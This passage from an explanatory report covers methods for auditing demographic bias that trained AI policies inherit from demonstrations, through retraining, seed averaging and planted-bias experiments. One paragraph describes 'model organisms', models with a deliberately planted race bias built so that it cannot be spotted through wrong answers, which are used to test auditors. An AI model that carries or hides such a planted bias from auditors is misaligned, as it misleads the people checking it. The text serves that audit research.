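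This is a reason not to blame the most recent training data by default. It is weaker evidence about inherited disparate treatment, because only a few of the biases concerned social groups and neither dataset consisted of decisions by people with a known prejudice. A large, consistent bias in a narrow set of hiring decisions could easily affect a hiring policy more than changing the general instruction data affected these models.

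In the repeated runs, some biases were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another, even though the model and data were the same. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the original developers' models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. An auditor who trains one policy on each of two datasets could therefore mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the data.

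### Changing the demonstrations

The direct test is to train the policy again on demonstrations in which people treated the groups alike. Let $D$ be the actual demonstrations and $D_{\text{equal}}$ the same situations with the unequal treatment corrected. Let $\bar G$ be the average audited gap over several training seeds, with the same starting model, training procedure and test pairs throughout. Then

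$$\text{inherited gap} = \bar G(D) - \bar G(D_{\text{equal}}).$$

If correcting the demonstrations does not change the audited gap, the inherited gap is zero, however large the audited gap is. The inherited gap can also be larger than the audited gap if the starting model has a gap in the opposite direction.

The correction has to change the recorded decisions. Shuffling the names on the applications and leaving the decisions alone is easier, but it can give the wrong answer. Once names no longer predict who got an interview, nothing in the records would train a policy to use them. Shuffling removes the effect of any prejudice the recruiters had, but it also removes any link between names and information missing from the file. In the earlier example, the drivers responded only to posture and treated everyone alike. Shuffling the pedestrians' races would still remove the car's 12-point gap,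 and the auditor would wrongly blame the drivers.

Used together, the two methods can separate these causes. In this invented example, a positive gap favours White applicants:

| What the policy learned from | Average audited gap | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations yet | −3 points | – |
| Demonstrations with names shuffled | −2 points | +1: fine-tuning itself |
| Demonstrations with decisions equalised | +1 point | +3: names as a proxy for missing information |
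| Actual demonstrations | +5 points | +4: the inherited gap |

Comparing only the first and last rows would attribute eight points to the demonstrations, twice the inherited gap.

These causes call for different remedies. Correcting the recruiters' decisions would remove the four inherited points, but the proxy effect would remain until the policy got the missing information. Isley and colleagues tried a remedy that ignores the cause. They averaged each applicant's predicted scores as a man and as a woman, which guarantees an audited gap of zero. The resulting models admitted substantially fewer women, and a weaker class, than models using the 396 relevant measures. The original model's preference for women had apparently compensated for missing information, and averaging removed that compensation.

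### How many training runs

Suppose the audited gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. With one run on each dataset, the standard error of the difference is $2\sqrt{2}$, or 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a four-point difference. With five runs on each, the standard error is $2\sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.3 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Detecting an inherited gap of two points 80% of the time would take about sixteen runs on each dataset.

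Testing each policy on more pairs doesn't help with this, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely. Training dozens of versions takes little compute for a small hiring model but a great deal for a large driving policy, so auditors of a large policy may have to test a smaller model and assume that the result carries over.

The average gap over seeds also describes the training procedure more than any one policy. A company deploys a single policy, whose gap may be above or below the average by chance.

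### Getting demonstrations with equal treatment

It is harder to know what fair demonstrators would have done. An auditor can't just adjust the records until both groups have the same interview rate, because the applicants may differ in qualifications. The auditor could instead give the recruiters the same applications again with randomly assigned names, estimate how much the names affect their decisions, and use that estimate to correct the records. But if the recruiters know about the test, they may discriminate less than they did before.

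If a company assigns applications to recruiters at random, all recruiters receive similar applicants, so a recruiter whose interview rates differ by race much more than a colleague's is probably treating the groups differently. The auditor can then retrain the policy without that recruiter's decisions. Removing any data can change a policy, so the auditor should also train a version that leaves out the same number of decisions chosen at random.

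When nobody can tell how prejudiced the demonstrators were, an auditor can add a known amount of bias to the records and measure how much of it reaches the policy. Rambachan and Roth's warning applies here too. The added bias should affect what the policy learns to predict, because a policy trained on outcomes instead of decisions may respond in the opposite direction.

### Planting a known bias

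The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues is the clearest published example. Their formula implies that the model inherits 0.91 points for every point by which the scores favour men over women. If the same proportion held for bias already in the scores, an auditor who found that scorers favoured men by one point could attribute about 0.9 points of the model's gap to that bias.

That proportion may not apply to other policies. Isley and colleagues used ridge regression, whose predictions change in direct proportion to the scores it learns from, so the formula fits almost exactly. They found that the agreement could be looser for random forests, which don't have this property, and a neural network could differ more. They also gave every man a boost that did not depend on his application, whereas real scorers might favour men only in borderline cases or in certain subjects.

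Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, planted bias in a longer training process with neural networks. Their task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, where mostly women do one job and mostly men do the other. The experiment went as follows:

1. A language model ranked the two possible recommendations for people with female and male names.
2. The researchers took the rankings that went against gender stereotypes and reversed a share $q$ of them, from none to all in steps of 20 percentage points.
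3. They trained reward models, which score answers, on 400 of these rankings.
4. Each reward model picked the better answer to 2,000 new prompts.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh policy to reproduce those picks.
6. They tested the policy on 200 new cases, each with a female and a male name.

The fifth step is behaviour cloning, with a biased reward model as the demonstrator. The researchers reported the share $s$ of recommendations that matched the stereotype, which is 50% for a policy that ignores names. The audited gap between how often men and women get the typically male job is $2s - 1$, so a share of 75% means a gap of 50 percentage points.

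With standard reward models, the share rose substantially as the researchers planted more bias. It also rose in film recommendations, although the researchers had planted bias only in the job rankings, so an audit confined to the original task could miss part of what a policy inherited. The planted bias had little effect when the reward instead came from a weighted list of explicit criteria. One criterion penalised treating people differently by group, and none could encode a preference for the stereotypical job.

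Gaebler and colleagues used the same random draws for every value of $q$, so each larger dose of bias included all the reversed rankings from the smaller ones, which makes the doses easier to compare. But they trained only one policy per setting, all with the same seed, and their confidence intervals cover only variation between test cases. The pattern across six doses and three base models makes it unlikely that the main result is due to the choice of seed, but the exact difference between two neighbouring doses is less reliable.

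Auditors can also check their methods by using planted bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests automated auditors on *model organisms*, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw. One organism has a bias involving patients' race. The control questions also mention a random ethnicity, so that an auditor can't find the bias just by noticing where ethnicity comes up. The experiment keeps the organism's accuracy similar with and without the bias, since an auditor could otherwise look for wrong answers. An audit of inheritance could use the same precautions. It should detect a planted bias of known size and find no inherited gap when the demonstrations are fair.

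No published study appears to have run the full test, which would involve training a policy on real human demonstrations, equalising the demonstrators' treatment of groups, retraining over several seeds and comparing paired audits. Isley and colleagues come closest because their scores came from people, but they added the bias themselves. Gaebler and colleagues altered rankings that came from language models. Both experiments tested single decisions.

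### Correcting a whole sequence

The test is harder for episodes, because an auditor who corrects an early decision has no record of what would have followed. Suppose recruiters interviewed only half of group B's borderline applicants. An auditor can change the other half's decisions from "reject" to "interview", but no interview notes or hiring decisions exist for those applicants.

The records of later decisions would still cover only the group B applicants whom the recruiters originally chose, who were stronger on average. If the file doesn't fully show how strong an applicant is, a policy trained on the corrected records may learn to favour group B after the interview. Fair recruiters would not have produced this gap, so the auditor's estimate of the inherited gap would be wrong.

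Generating the missing interviews with a language model would add whatever biases that model has. It is safer to collect new episodes in which the group signal is assigned at random and recorded but hidden from the demonstrators. This could be done in a driving simulator by showing the driver a neutral figure and adding the pedestrian's appearance to the recorded images afterwards. Appearance would then be unrelated to everything else in the scene, so the new episodes would remove proxy effects as well as prejudice, as shuffling names does.
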